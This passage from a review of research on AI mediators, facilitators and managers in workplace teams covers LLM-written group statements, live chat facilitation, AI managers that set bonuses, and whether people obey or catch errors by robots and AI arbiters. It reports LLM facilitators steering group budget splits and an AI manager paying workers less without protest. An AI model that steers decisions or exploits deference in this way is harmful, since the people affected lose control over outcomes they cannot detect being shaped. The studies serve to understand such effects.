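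The tuning matters because Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to produce statements that people will endorse. Its training objective is much like the goal of Kydd's neutral mediator, who wants agreement and has a reason to say whatever brings it about. Members would also struggle to detect a misleading statement, since they write their opinions privately and learn about the others' views mainly through the machine.

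The critique stage partly addresses this concern by letting members object before the statement is final. In the three large samples, members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time, and a further experiment showed that the critiques were responsible for this preference. Members were therefore not just approving whatever the machine wrote. But a member who would notice that a statement leaves out her own view could easily miss that it misrepresents someone else's.

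Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, warns in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who believe AI statements are inherently neutral may examine them less critically. He calls for research into whether people judge an AI's statement differently from an identical one by a human mediator. He also objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another. They may have agreed only on the wording of a statement. This matters especially for a team, whose members have to work together after the statement is written.

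Other critics question the goal itself. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that the machine's design puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, want the machine to consider how much each person stands to gain or lose. As designed, it gives everyone an equal vote, so a colleague who never works weekends would have as much say as Karl.

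The developers accept that the machine doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and that its statement may be ill-informed if the opinions it receives are. If Ines and Karl both misremembered the rule on swaps, it could write a statement that broke the rule and that they both endorsed. The developers have since added that the model that predicts rankings might be less accurate for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English. The simulated election would then count every vote equally but get some of the votes wrong. They have also acknowledged that the voting rule could be designed to give minorities more weight, which supports Cohen and Kugelberg's view that the outcome depends on choices users may not know about.

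### Steering in live discussions

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put language models into the live text chats of three-person groups. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and then privately split it again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence over where the money went. Two studies had a combined budget of $7,200 in real donations.

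The first study, with 204 participants, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) that had only a short instruction to help the group agree. The second, with 675 participants, used only Gemini. Each group did one round with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles for dealing with problems such as premature agreement, and one with no facilitator, in random order.

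The main measure was how much a group's consensus rose during the discussion. Parisi and colleagues calculated consensus from Krippendorff's α, a statistic that is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. They rescaled it as (300α + 100)/4, so perfect agreement scored 100 and chance agreement 25. Facilitation did not significantly increase the rise in consensus. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after the first round's discussion was already 91. The members all had the same information about the charities and few reasons to quarrel, unlike Ines and Karl.

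The table shows what happened in the second study's discussions, on average.

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Principles-based facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
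| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |

The summarising facilitator wrote more than the three people combined. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as much as its groups. Having a facilitator did not clearly make participation more equal, since the small differences in the inequality row could easily be due to chance.

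Parisi and colleagues call the result in the last row algorithmic steering. If three charities were sharing $2,400, a drop of 5.5 percentage points would cost one of them $132. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that this happened because facilitators often repeated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. A figure in an official-looking summary can become everyone else's starting point, so a model can steer a group even if it isn't biased for or against the charity. The shifts tended to be larger for charities whose shares varied most among unfacilitated groups.

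Parisi and colleagues did not plan the steering analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a shift. The *p*-values for the Global Fund for Women were below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. They would be less convincing if the test treated a group's three members as independent, because discussion makes their answers more alike. Only about 75 groups would have discussed each charity under each condition. The researchers also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study, but that study had no unfacilitated groups of its own. The steering finding needs a planned replication, preferably with predictions made beforehand about which charities will gain or lose.

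Participants significantly preferred the rounds with a facilitator. They often praised the summariser for giving the discussion structure and the principles-based facilitator for asking useful questions. They also mentioned inclusion 196 times across the two facilitators, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because messages were no more evenly spread among members than without a facilitator. That may be too harsh, since a member who sends two messages can feel more included if a summary mentions both, and message counts wouldn't show this. But feeling included is poor evidence that quieter members had more influence.

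Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions that shifted allocations, so a team couldn't rely on its members' satisfaction to reveal steering. Because the researchers compared conditions, not individuals, the result doesn't show that the people whom the facilitator steered most also trusted it most.

The experiment had no human facilitator. Parisi and colleagues explain that few organisations would pay for one in a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative is no facilitator. Still, a human chair who repeated people's figures might have shifted the budget just as much. We also can't say that the steered groups were wrong, because there was no correct way to divide the budget.

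### More facts, but no better choice

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared AI facilitators with human ones on a task that had a best answer. In the study, 281 groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, but no member saw them all. If each advantage counts as one point and each drawback as minus one, the full set of facts gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts each member saw give Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because a group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know.

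The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text. Some had no help, and some saw a single message at the start reminding them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained sixth participant or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
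|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts raised favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with an AI facilitator raised 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI, GPT-4o, addressed particular people more often, with remarks such as "Red, we haven't heard from you". It did this in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants found these remarks helpful, and others felt singled out.

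The extra facts did not lead to better choices. In 63% of the AI-facilitated groups, the facts that members raised were enough to put Eldoron ahead, but only 23% of the groups chose it. Members had initially favoured Myloria, and points about Myloria seemed to influence the decision more than points about the other cities. The differences between conditions in the bottom row could all be due to chance. The study is too small to rule out harm or a modest benefit from an AI facilitator. With about 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 23 percentage points to a rise of 7 points in the share of groups choosing correctly, compared with having no facilitator.

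Participation became more equal in one sense here but not in Parisi and colleagues' study. Alsobay and colleagues counted who contributed new facts, whereas Parisi and colleagues counted messages. GPT-4o also had explicit instructions to draw people out, and it is easier to stay silent in a group of five than in a group of three.

Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to the quality of the decision. Participants rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at getting people to share information and at summarising it, but also as more distracting. Groups in all four conditions felt about equally productive.

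In the Saturday dispute, a facilitator like this might get a quiet colleague to mention that she heard Karl state his condition in the corridor. But if the team had already decided that Karl was unreliable, it might still rule against him.

### Mediating a heated dispute

In Hale and Gratch's study, AI mediators calmed angry sellers better than novice humans did. The researchers also measured what the parties gained from their agreements. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues (the refund, two hostile reviews and apologies) to show how much each mattered, and the researchers scored the final deal against those priorities, counting a walk-away as zero.

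When the two sides' priorities differed enough to leave room for a good trade, sellers gained more with an AI mediator than with a human one (*p* = 0.04). The difference in the two sides' combined gains fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056), and buyers' gains did not differ significantly. This suggests that an AI mediator can change the terms of a deal even if it doesn't make a deal more likely, but the evidence is weak. The analysis excluded disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator is better than none.

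Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, but the parties could not see each other's division. A mediator between Ines and Karl might lack this advantage. It is much easier to propose that one side give up a refund in exchange for the removal of a review if you already know which matters more to each side. Colleagues may not want to disclose their priorities so openly, particularly to a system that their employer runs.

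The evidence on emotion also has a weakness, because it relies on a language model's scores that only partly matched human ratings. The model's score for negative emotion in the sellers' messages, which combined anger, fear and sadness, fell from 0.24 before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 after it. When Hale and Gratch compared the model's scores with human ratings of 50 messages, the two matched moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the types of mediator was not quite statistically significant. The AI mediators probably had a calming effect, but its size is uncertain.

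### Active help and neutrality

The mediators that suggested trades did more than pass messages, and the students who tried the chatbot Spritz thought this kind of help could make an AI less neutral. When Cheng and colleagues asked them what a future version should do, they proposed an adviser to assess options, a translator to explain one field's terms to another, and a challenger to raise awkward questions. They thought translation was compatible with neutrality but were less sure about advice and challenges, because an AI that assesses options has to favour some over others.

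The students valued the chatbot's lack of a stake in the outcome. One thought people would concede more easily to an AI than to a teammate, and another said the chatbot could question the team with "relatively little baggage". But they also saw its lack of a stake as a reason to discount its opinions, since it would not face the consequences of the decision. One compared it to a consultant, who "does not need to be responsible for our decision".

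Even Spritz's limited role could affect the outcome. One student said its private questions had "strengthened the arguments for my position". If a mediator does this with every member, the team could end up better prepared to argue but no closer to agreeing. The study is too small to show whether that happens, but it suggests that a team might give an AI facilitator more influence when it is only summarising, because it seems most neutral then. The steering that Parisi and colleagues reported appeared to come from such summaries.

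### The AI's words or its reputation for neutrality

A group might follow an AI mediator because its proposals are good, or because members think a machine is impartial. Most of these experiments can't separate these two reasons, because groups with an AI mediator usually knew it was an AI.

| Study | What participants knew | What the AI's effect could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | An algorithm wrote the group statements | The statements, or a belief that an algorithm is objective |
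| Parisi and colleagues | Whether an AI system was present | The messages, the presence of any facilitator, or a belief that an AI is neutral |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Whether the facilitator was a person or an AI | The messages and their timing, or beliefs about AI |
| Hale and Gratch | Nothing until afterwards | Mainly the messages, unless sellers guessed |

Hale and Gratch come closest to separating the effect of a mediator's words from the effect of knowing that an AI wrote them. They told sellers only at the end which of the other parties were AI, and they made sellers with an AI mediator wait in an online lobby for about five minutes on average, as they might for a person. Some sellers may still have guessed from the polished messages. The experiment also can't show what effect knowing the mediator was an AI would have had, since nobody was told beforehand.

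Comparing two versions of an AI also helps, because participants' beliefs about AI should be much the same for both. Tessler and colleagues compared revised statements from an AI that had been given the group members' critiques with statements from one that had not. Groups ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, so a statement's content matters. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the shift in opinions came from content, or whether the same statement would have persuaded fewer people under a human's name.

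To find out, researchers could vary the writer and the label separately. Suppose they show teams a summary that is slanted against Karl and record how many members accept it. These figures are invented:

| | Members think a person wrote it | Members think an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 40% accept | 50% accept |
| An AI wrote it | 45% accept | 60% accept |

In this example, members defer most when an AI's fluent summary is also labeled as an AI's. An ordinary comparison between a human facilitator and an AI one would give only the 40% and the 60%. The other two cells show where the 20-point gap comes from. The AI's wording adds 5 points when members think a person wrote the summary and 10 when they think an AI did. The AI label adds 10 points to the person's summary and 15 to the AI's.

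The label might work for a reason other than perceived neutrality, such as a belief that AI systems are accurate or thorough. Researchers could test this by telling some teams that the employer had instructed the AI to keep to the published rota whenever the evidence was unclear. If members of those teams accepted the slanted summary just as often, their trust would have little to do with thinking the AI was neutral.

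## Do team members follow an AI system that is put in charge of them?

Mediators and facilitators influence a group mainly through what they write. An AI manager can also set pay, assign tasks and decide who gets the credit, so people may follow it for reasons that have little to do with whether they think it is neutral or right. In one experiment, people worked as willingly for an AI manager as for human managers who paid them more. In another, some people followed a robot's instructions after noticing that the instructions were wrong. But people often obey a machine in charge less than they would obey a person, and researchers disagree about why.

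### Less pay, and no less willing

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players as workers in a workplace set up inside the video game Minecraft. In each of three rounds, workers had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which earned a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. The workers had already rated themselves on the same scale, so they had some idea of what bonus they deserved.

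The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a human, a fellow participant who had finished the training quickly. The second was a human who saw an AI system's recommendation before each rating. The third was that AI system itself, which followed human-defined rules based on how fast a worker progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI system, a decision tree that had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of recorded games.

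| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, rating themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents (implied) |
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but the workers rated their evaluations as equally fair on average, and their motivation did not fall significantly. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. The researchers measured motivation by asking about enjoyment, effort, pressure and freedom of choice.

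The ratings help explain the difference. The rule-based AI saved money almost entirely by withholding the top grade. It gave the bottom grade less often than human managers did, so fewer of its workers went without a bonus, and the rating it gave most often was the one most workers had given themselves. It may have avoided conflict partly because it disappointed few people. The decision-tree AI, by contrast, gave no bonus in nearly half of its ratings.

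However, workers also reacted less strongly to ratings from the rule-based AI, minding low ones less and being less pleased with high ones. Under human managers, perceived fairness depended heavily on how a worker's rating compared with their own estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, compared with getting a lower rating than expected, getting the expected rating raised perceived fairness by 0.72 and getting a higher one raised it by 1.30. Under the rule-based AI, these effects were smaller by 0.41 and 0.69, more than half in each case.

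### Is it because the manager is impersonal?

Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm as objective and without intentions, so a poor rating from one doesn't feel like an insult. Choi and Chao's participants reacted similarly when they imagined losing a dispute, but Dong and colleagues used real money. They warn of "silent exploitation". Workers' anger normally limits how badly a manager can treat them, and an employer who installs an AI manager may escape that limit.

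They support this explanation with the results for human managers who received AI advice. Those managers gave ratings closer to the AI's. Although a human delivered these ratings, perceived fairness again depended on how the rating compared with the worker's own.

This explanation fits the decision-tree AI less well. Workers under both AI managers saw the same robot avatar and the same statement that their manager was an AI program, but only the rule-based AI produced a significantly muted reaction. So knowing that a machine is judging them can't be enough to stop people from minding a low rating. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the harsher pay cuts, the different logic of the ratings, or both could have made the difference. They also inferred the muted emotions from the fairness ratings rather than measuring emotion directly.

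The study is also too small to show that the rule-based AI did no damage. The estimated effect of that AI on fairness was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.33 to 0.33. The data therefore can't rule out a drop of 0.33, which is most of the 0.41 drop found for the decision-tree AI.

We also can't say how many workers accepted a wrong rating, because nobody established the correct ratings. The human managers may have been generous, since they rated workers as advanced more often than the workers did themselves. The experiment shows that people tolerated lower ratings from a machine, but it offers little evidence about whether they could detect an error.

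Dong and colleagues list several other limits. The workers were mostly young men, the session lasted about 40 minutes, and the human managers could not talk to their workers as real managers do. The sums were also small. Working for the rule-based AI cost the average worker 33 cents over three rounds, compared with a basic participation fee of $7.80.

The most important limitation in applying these findings to teams is probably that the workers could not talk to one another. A worker whom the AI rated as intermediate three times could not find out that it had rated almost nobody as advanced. Colleagues in an office can compare their ratings, and may discover unfairness that none of them could have seen alone.

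### Robots with authority

Much of the research on obeying machines uses robots, and its results conflict. *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023) reported that a robot given power can sway people's decisions more than a human can. The research summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant worked with both a human and a robot, and participants were more influenced by whichever had authority. This is a weaker claim, since it means only that authority increases the influence of both robots and people. To show that authority adds more to a robot's influence than to a person's, researchers have to compare a robot in power with a human in the same position.

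Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto found that authority made a robot less persuasive. They had 32 people do memory tasks and puzzles with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Participants gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter, calling them into a room with no human present and running the session. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, everyone did the tasks twice, first with Pepper offering money for correct answers and then with it threatening to deduct money for incorrect ones.

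Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge* reports that the robot Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper. When it was in charge as the experimenter, it persuaded about 45% of women and 25% of men. The researcher, Saunderson, had expected it to be more persuasive in charge, because people usually are when they have authority. With 16 participants in each condition, the gap between men and women depends on a handful of people.

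The experiment also varied more than Pepper's rank. Participants who met Pepper as a helper had a human in charge who vouched for it, while the others walked into a room and wondered where the person was. Saunderson recalled that most of the second group were visibly uncomfortable at first. A team whose human manager introduces an AI arbiter and stays involved is closer to the first group, even if the AI makes the decisions.

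Other experiments have measured whether people keep working when a robot tells them to. Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, found that about half of their participants continued a tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. SWPS University describes a similar experiment in which participants changed file extensions, and a human or robot supervisor urged them on when they paused. Participants changed 355 files on average under the human supervisor and 224 under the robot.

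Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because the studies measured different behaviours. Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people changed their minds about a puzzle, while the file-renaming experiment measured whether people followed orders. People can follow a manager's orders even if they think little of the manager's opinions.

### Does legitimacy reconcile the results?

Saunderson suggested afterwards that people did not see Pepper as a legitimate authority. In his view, people accept an authority when they feel they share its goals and trust it to help achieve them, and few participants had any history with robots. He also considered another explanation, that a robot in charge threatened people's status or independence, particularly men's.

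Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, review definitions of power and treat authority as the kind that people comply with because they think it proper. A robot can have power without authority if it controls someone's bonus but that person sees no good reason why it should. Acting dominant doesn't seem to give a robot more influence. The review describes many studies in which it didn't, and one in which people who watched a dominant robot on video found it less trustworthy.

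Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders*, tested the role of legitimacy in three experiments with 431 participants. Participants made allocation decisions under uncertainty, working online with a leader who had the final say and controlled the bonuses. In the first two experiments, the researchers varied whether the robot or the human had power. They also varied whether that power seemed legitimate, by changing what participants learned about the leader's competence or the fairness of the procedure that put the leader in charge. Some participants received no explanation. People complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power seemed illegitimate.

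In their third experiment, Cao and colleagues measured how legitimate people considered a human or robot leader in a more natural collaboration, rather than manipulating legitimacy. Participants saw the robot as less legitimate, and this statistically accounted for their lower compliance. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments because people who decide not to follow a leader may justify their choice by calling the leader illegitimate.

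Differences in how legitimate the robot's authority seemed could explain several of the conflicting results. Participants could not tell from Pepper's role as experimenter why a robot should be running the study. In an experiment that Hou and colleagues review, people usually followed a human experimenter over a robot, but followed the robot when they considered it part of their own group and the human had little authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention* cites research by Jois and Wagner in which people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot. Perhaps people accept a machine assigning them work but not penalising them, which would matter for an AI manager that can do both.

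But if we judge a robot's legitimacy by whether people followed it, legitimacy can explain any result and so predicts nothing. The first two experiments by Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by varying legitimacy in advance. To apply the explanation to the older experiments, researchers would have to repeat them with a separate measure of whether people considered the robot's power proper. The effect Cao and colleagues found may also be limited to similar settings, since their robot was mostly virtual, the collaboration was simulated, and the attempt to change legitimacy was fairly weak.

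Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests that an AI manager's legitimacy depends on how it behaves as well as on its being appointed. Both AI managers had the same power and the same introduction, but workers thought only the harsher one was less fair than a human. A team might accept an AI manager on its first day and stop accepting it after a month of getting poor ratings from it.

Seeing a leader as more legitimate doesn't necessarily make people better at judging when to defer to it. A leader's proven competence is some evidence that its next decision will be right, while the fact that the company chose it through a fair vote gives people a reason to obey but little reason to stop checking its decisions. In both cases, people may accept more of its wrong decisions as well as more of its right ones, as with the titles in status characteristics theory.

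Impartiality is another possible basis for legitimacy. In 2025 Albania appointed a virtual minister, Diella, for public procurement on the promise that it would be incorruptible. The system can't be bribed, but officials can still write the criteria for a tender, choose which documents it reads or change its instructions. Companies would have to comply with an official award whether or not they thought it impartial, so their compliance wouldn't show that they trusted the system. Better tests of the promise would be whether more companies bid, whether prices fall, and how often losing bidders win on appeal.

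### Noticing the error and doing it anyway

People who follow a mistaken instruction may have noticed the mistake. In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang (2023) had participants prepare two recipes at a pretend stove while a robot arm handed them ingredients. A screen next to the robot showed the current recipe. Once in each recipe, the robot handed over the wrong ingredient, either a mushroom instead of sausage or zucchini instead of spinach.

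The robot supervised some participants, giving spoken instructions at every step and supplying ingredients without being asked. For others, it was a subordinate that said it was still learning and waited for requests. Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor and in none of 35 with the subordinate.

In four of the nine cases, the participants did not notice the error. In the other five, they said aloud that something was wrong, with remarks such as "that is a mushroom", and then chopped the ingredient or put it in the pot anyway. Better labels might have helped the first four participants, but the other five had already recognized the ingredient.

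These five participants voiced a doubt but did not act on it, and a robot arm running a fixed program could not respond. An AI manager with a chat window might answer such a doubt, and the answer could correct the mistake or talk the person out of a sound objection.

Eight of the nine cases occurred in the first recipe, so just over half of the 15 people in the analysis who had a supervisor robot cooked the wrong ingredient the first time. In the second recipe, the robot announced its mistake after three seconds, and only one person went ahead with the wrong ingredient. Karli and colleagues think the announcement resolved people's doubts. But this recipe always came second, after participants had already seen the robot make a mistake, so experience could explain some of the improvement.

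The difference between supervisor and subordinate is large for such a small study, but authority may not be the only cause. The supervisor also seemed more expert, because only the subordinate had said it was still learning. Participants with the subordinate had to ask for each ingredient by name, so they were well placed to notice a wrong one, such as a mushroom instead of sausage. The researchers excluded five people who had worked with the supervisor but did not see it as one. If none of those five cooked a wrong ingredient, including them would lower the rate from 30% to about 23%. The stove was pretend, so nobody risked ruining a meal by going along with the robot.

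Karli and colleagues conclude that the wish to obey authority overcame people's own judgement. Some participants may instead have reasoned that an expert robot knew something they didn't. Silence in a team would be similarly ambiguous. Ines might say nothing when she sees that an AI manager has assigned two people to the same desk, either because she fears the manager or because she assumes it knows about a change in the plan. Asking her would be the simplest way to find out which.

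### The same decision under a different label

People's judgement of an AI manager can depend on details unrelated to its decisions. Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 American adults into teams of three and asked each team to decide which of five cartoon figures was a robber, a question with no obvious answer. The teams had four minutes to discuss it by chat. The researchers told participants that a manager would then give the best player a £0.50 bonus, and described the manager as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. In fact there was no manager, and the winner was picked at random.

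Before the task, participants rated human managers somewhat more favourably than AI ones. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair than before, and were more willing to work with a similar manager again. Male managers, both human and AI, benefited most. Losers generally lowered their ratings, most of all for AI managers labelled female, though the differences between managers were statistically significant only among men.

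Cui and Yasseri also measured how much people thought they deserved the bonus by subtracting the average rating each participant gave their two teammates' contributions from the rating they gave their own. Someone who gave herself 8 out of 10 and her teammates 6 and 4 would score 3. When they did not win, people with higher scores judged the manager more harshly, whether it was human or AI. This effect was stronger for human managers among women, but there was no clear difference among men. The result for women resembles the milder reaction to machines in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

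The evidence for the gender effect is somewhat indirect. The main statistical model compares each group of losers with people who won under a male human manager. Losers who rated a female AI therefore differ from this baseline group in three ways: the result, the kind of manager and the manager's gender. The drop in ratings is significant for some managers and not for others, but that doesn't show that the drops differ from each other. Comparing losers' ratings across managers tests the gender effect more directly, and that comparison showed a clear difference only among men.

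The result still complicates the finding that people who lose a dispute see an AI as fairer than a human. If an employer gives an AI manager a woman's name and face, people who lose might no longer see it as that much fairer, even if its decisions stay the same. Because the winner was chosen at random, winners had no reason to rate the manager as fairer than losers did. Ratings of a manager's fairness may reflect whether people won and who they thought was deciding more than how fair the manager was.

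Disclosing that a decision came from an AI can also make people less likely to favour it. *AI Leadership* (Stock-Homburg, 2025) reports two online experiments with about 300 participants each. Leaders preferred decisions by generative AI when they did not know the source, but favoured human leaders when they did. Leaders have a reason to dislike the idea that software could do their job. Team members have less to lose and might react differently.

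If the AI's decisions were better, rejecting them because they came from an AI would be under-deference. But readers' preference for the decisions doesn't show that they were better, because language models write fluently and a decision can read well without being right.

### How following becomes the default

Workers may follow an AI manager without trusting it, because departing from its decisions is more trouble than following them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems at work. Five of them worked with systems that the researchers call managers because staff were expected to follow their output. These systems scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended whom to hire.

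A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation had become the starting point. Team members could agree with it without giving a reason, but "if you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team". The system had no formal power to overrule anyone, but it had influence because colleagues expected this explanation.

Suppose a recruiter values choosing the right one of two candidates at 10 points, and loses 4 points in time and awkwardness if she has to explain a departure from the AI's choice. If *p* is her probability that the AI has picked the wrong candidate, overruling it gains her 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average, before she subtracts the 4. Overruling is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.7, so she will let the AI's choice stand even when she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong.

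A recruiter who accepts the AI's choice despite disagreeing with it isn't deferring in the strict sense, because she has judged the merits herself. But her behaviour looks the same as deference, so a company that counted how often recruiters accepted the AI's choice might conclude that they trusted it.

Requiring people to explain why they overruled a system discourages them from overruling a good one on a whim, and the reversals that remain will tend to be the ones they feel surest about. But some recommendations will stand even though the reviewer thinks they are probably wrong. Requiring a short explanation for agreeing as well would remove the imbalance, though people might soon start writing the same sentence every time.

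Not everyone complies. A worker at a restaurant or shop chain said that when someone came to check whether the crew was following the scheduling system, they would follow it for a while, but "eventually, we just go back to what we ...". A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. Both could be right, because a worker who sees only her own assignment may not know that another team depends on it, and the analyst may not know which local conditions the system leaves out.

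Lee and colleagues also interviewed five bank employees whose systems approved or refused loans. They call the system's role "arbiter", though it decides about customers and doesn't settle disputes between colleagues. The employees had to explain decisions they had not made and often did not understand. One described two friends in very similar circumstances and could not explain why only one of them got a loan. Others said the system gave them little opportunity to take into account that a customer had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster.

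A human team leader could end up in the same position with an AI arbiter. If the software rules that Karl works on Saturday, Karl will probably complain to the team leader, who may be unable to change the ruling or see the reasons for it. She then has to choose between defending a decision she can't explain and admitting that she can't help. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a person has to answer for a decision the system made.

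Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Each role came mainly from one line of work, so some of the differences could come from the industry, such as restaurants or banks, rather than from the kind of authority the AI had. The interviews also don't establish how often the systems were wrong.

Workers seem to want to question patterns more than single decisions. One chain worker wondered why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar", and guessed that the system assigned people by speed or skill, but had no way to check. A single bar shift is hardly worth disputing, and an explanation of one assignment wouldn't show whether the system kept giving the same person the better job.

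Once the system assigned the work, the same worker had much less reason to talk to managers and colleagues, and missed doing so. Those conversations had also been a way to ask for an exception or find out how others were doing. An AI manager that replaces such conversations could make patterns in its decisions harder to notice, even if nobody designed it to.

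## Do groups catch an AI system's errors?

Whether a group corrects an AI arbiter's mistakes more reliably than one person depends largely on what the group does when somebody notices one. Suppose the arbiter misreads a chat log, and each of five colleagues has an independent 30% chance of spotting the error. If one objection is enough to correct the ruling, the chance of correction is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if overturning the ruling takes a majority vote, and people vote only on what they noticed themselves, at least three of the five have to spot the error. The chance of that is about 16%, roughly half the chance for one person deciding alone.

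Most teams fall between these extremes, because the person who notices a mistake can try to persuade the others. Members' chances of noticing are also rarely independent. If all five read the same AI summary, and it omits the message in which Karl stated his condition, they may all miss the error.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI system's help to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, though they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. This gives little reason to think groups are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

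### Turning down bad advice and still choosing badly

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, asked 81 teams of German-speaking students to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job. As in Alsobay and colleagues' task, nobody had read all the facts. The full set of 40 gave one candidate, Gamma, seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others four good and six bad. But most of Gamma's good points were known to only some members, so most people were likely to start out preferring another candidate.

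Some teams could consult a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that it had relevant information, but not how much.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Candidate the AI recommended | – | Gamma | One of the others |
| Teams that took its advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

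The teams could tell good advice from bad to some extent, taking the right advice about twice as often as the wrong advice. But rejecting the wrong advice did little for their accuracy. Teams with the partly informed AI chose Gamma about as often as teams with no AI, and both did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. With four candidates, a team can reject one wrong answer and settle on another, which can't happen when there are only two options. Many workplace disputes also have more than two possible outcomes. If Ines and Karl's colleagues reject a ruling that Karl works all of Saturday, they could still choose badly among Ines working, splitting the shift and asking a third person.

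The teams also made little use of the AI's facts, which were true even when its recommendation was wrong. Teams with the partly informed AI needed those facts to work out that Gamma was best, but only five of the 22 teams that received its full list of facts chose Gamma. Eight teams in that condition chose Gamma overall, and all of them had at least one member who had preferred it before the discussion.

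Zercher and colleagues think the difference was whether anyone could confirm the AI's information. When the AI had all the information, at least one team member had read each fact it mentioned. When only the AI had a piece of information, nobody could confirm it, and the teams questioned it more and trusted it less. People are similarly suspicious of information that only one colleague has. The experiment allowed no other tools, whereas a team whose arbiter cites a forgotten message can check the chat log.

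The comparison is imperfect because the partly informed AI worked with two people and the fully informed one with three. The study used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. It also had no individuals working alone, so it can't show that a team catches errors that one person would miss.

### When several AI systems agree

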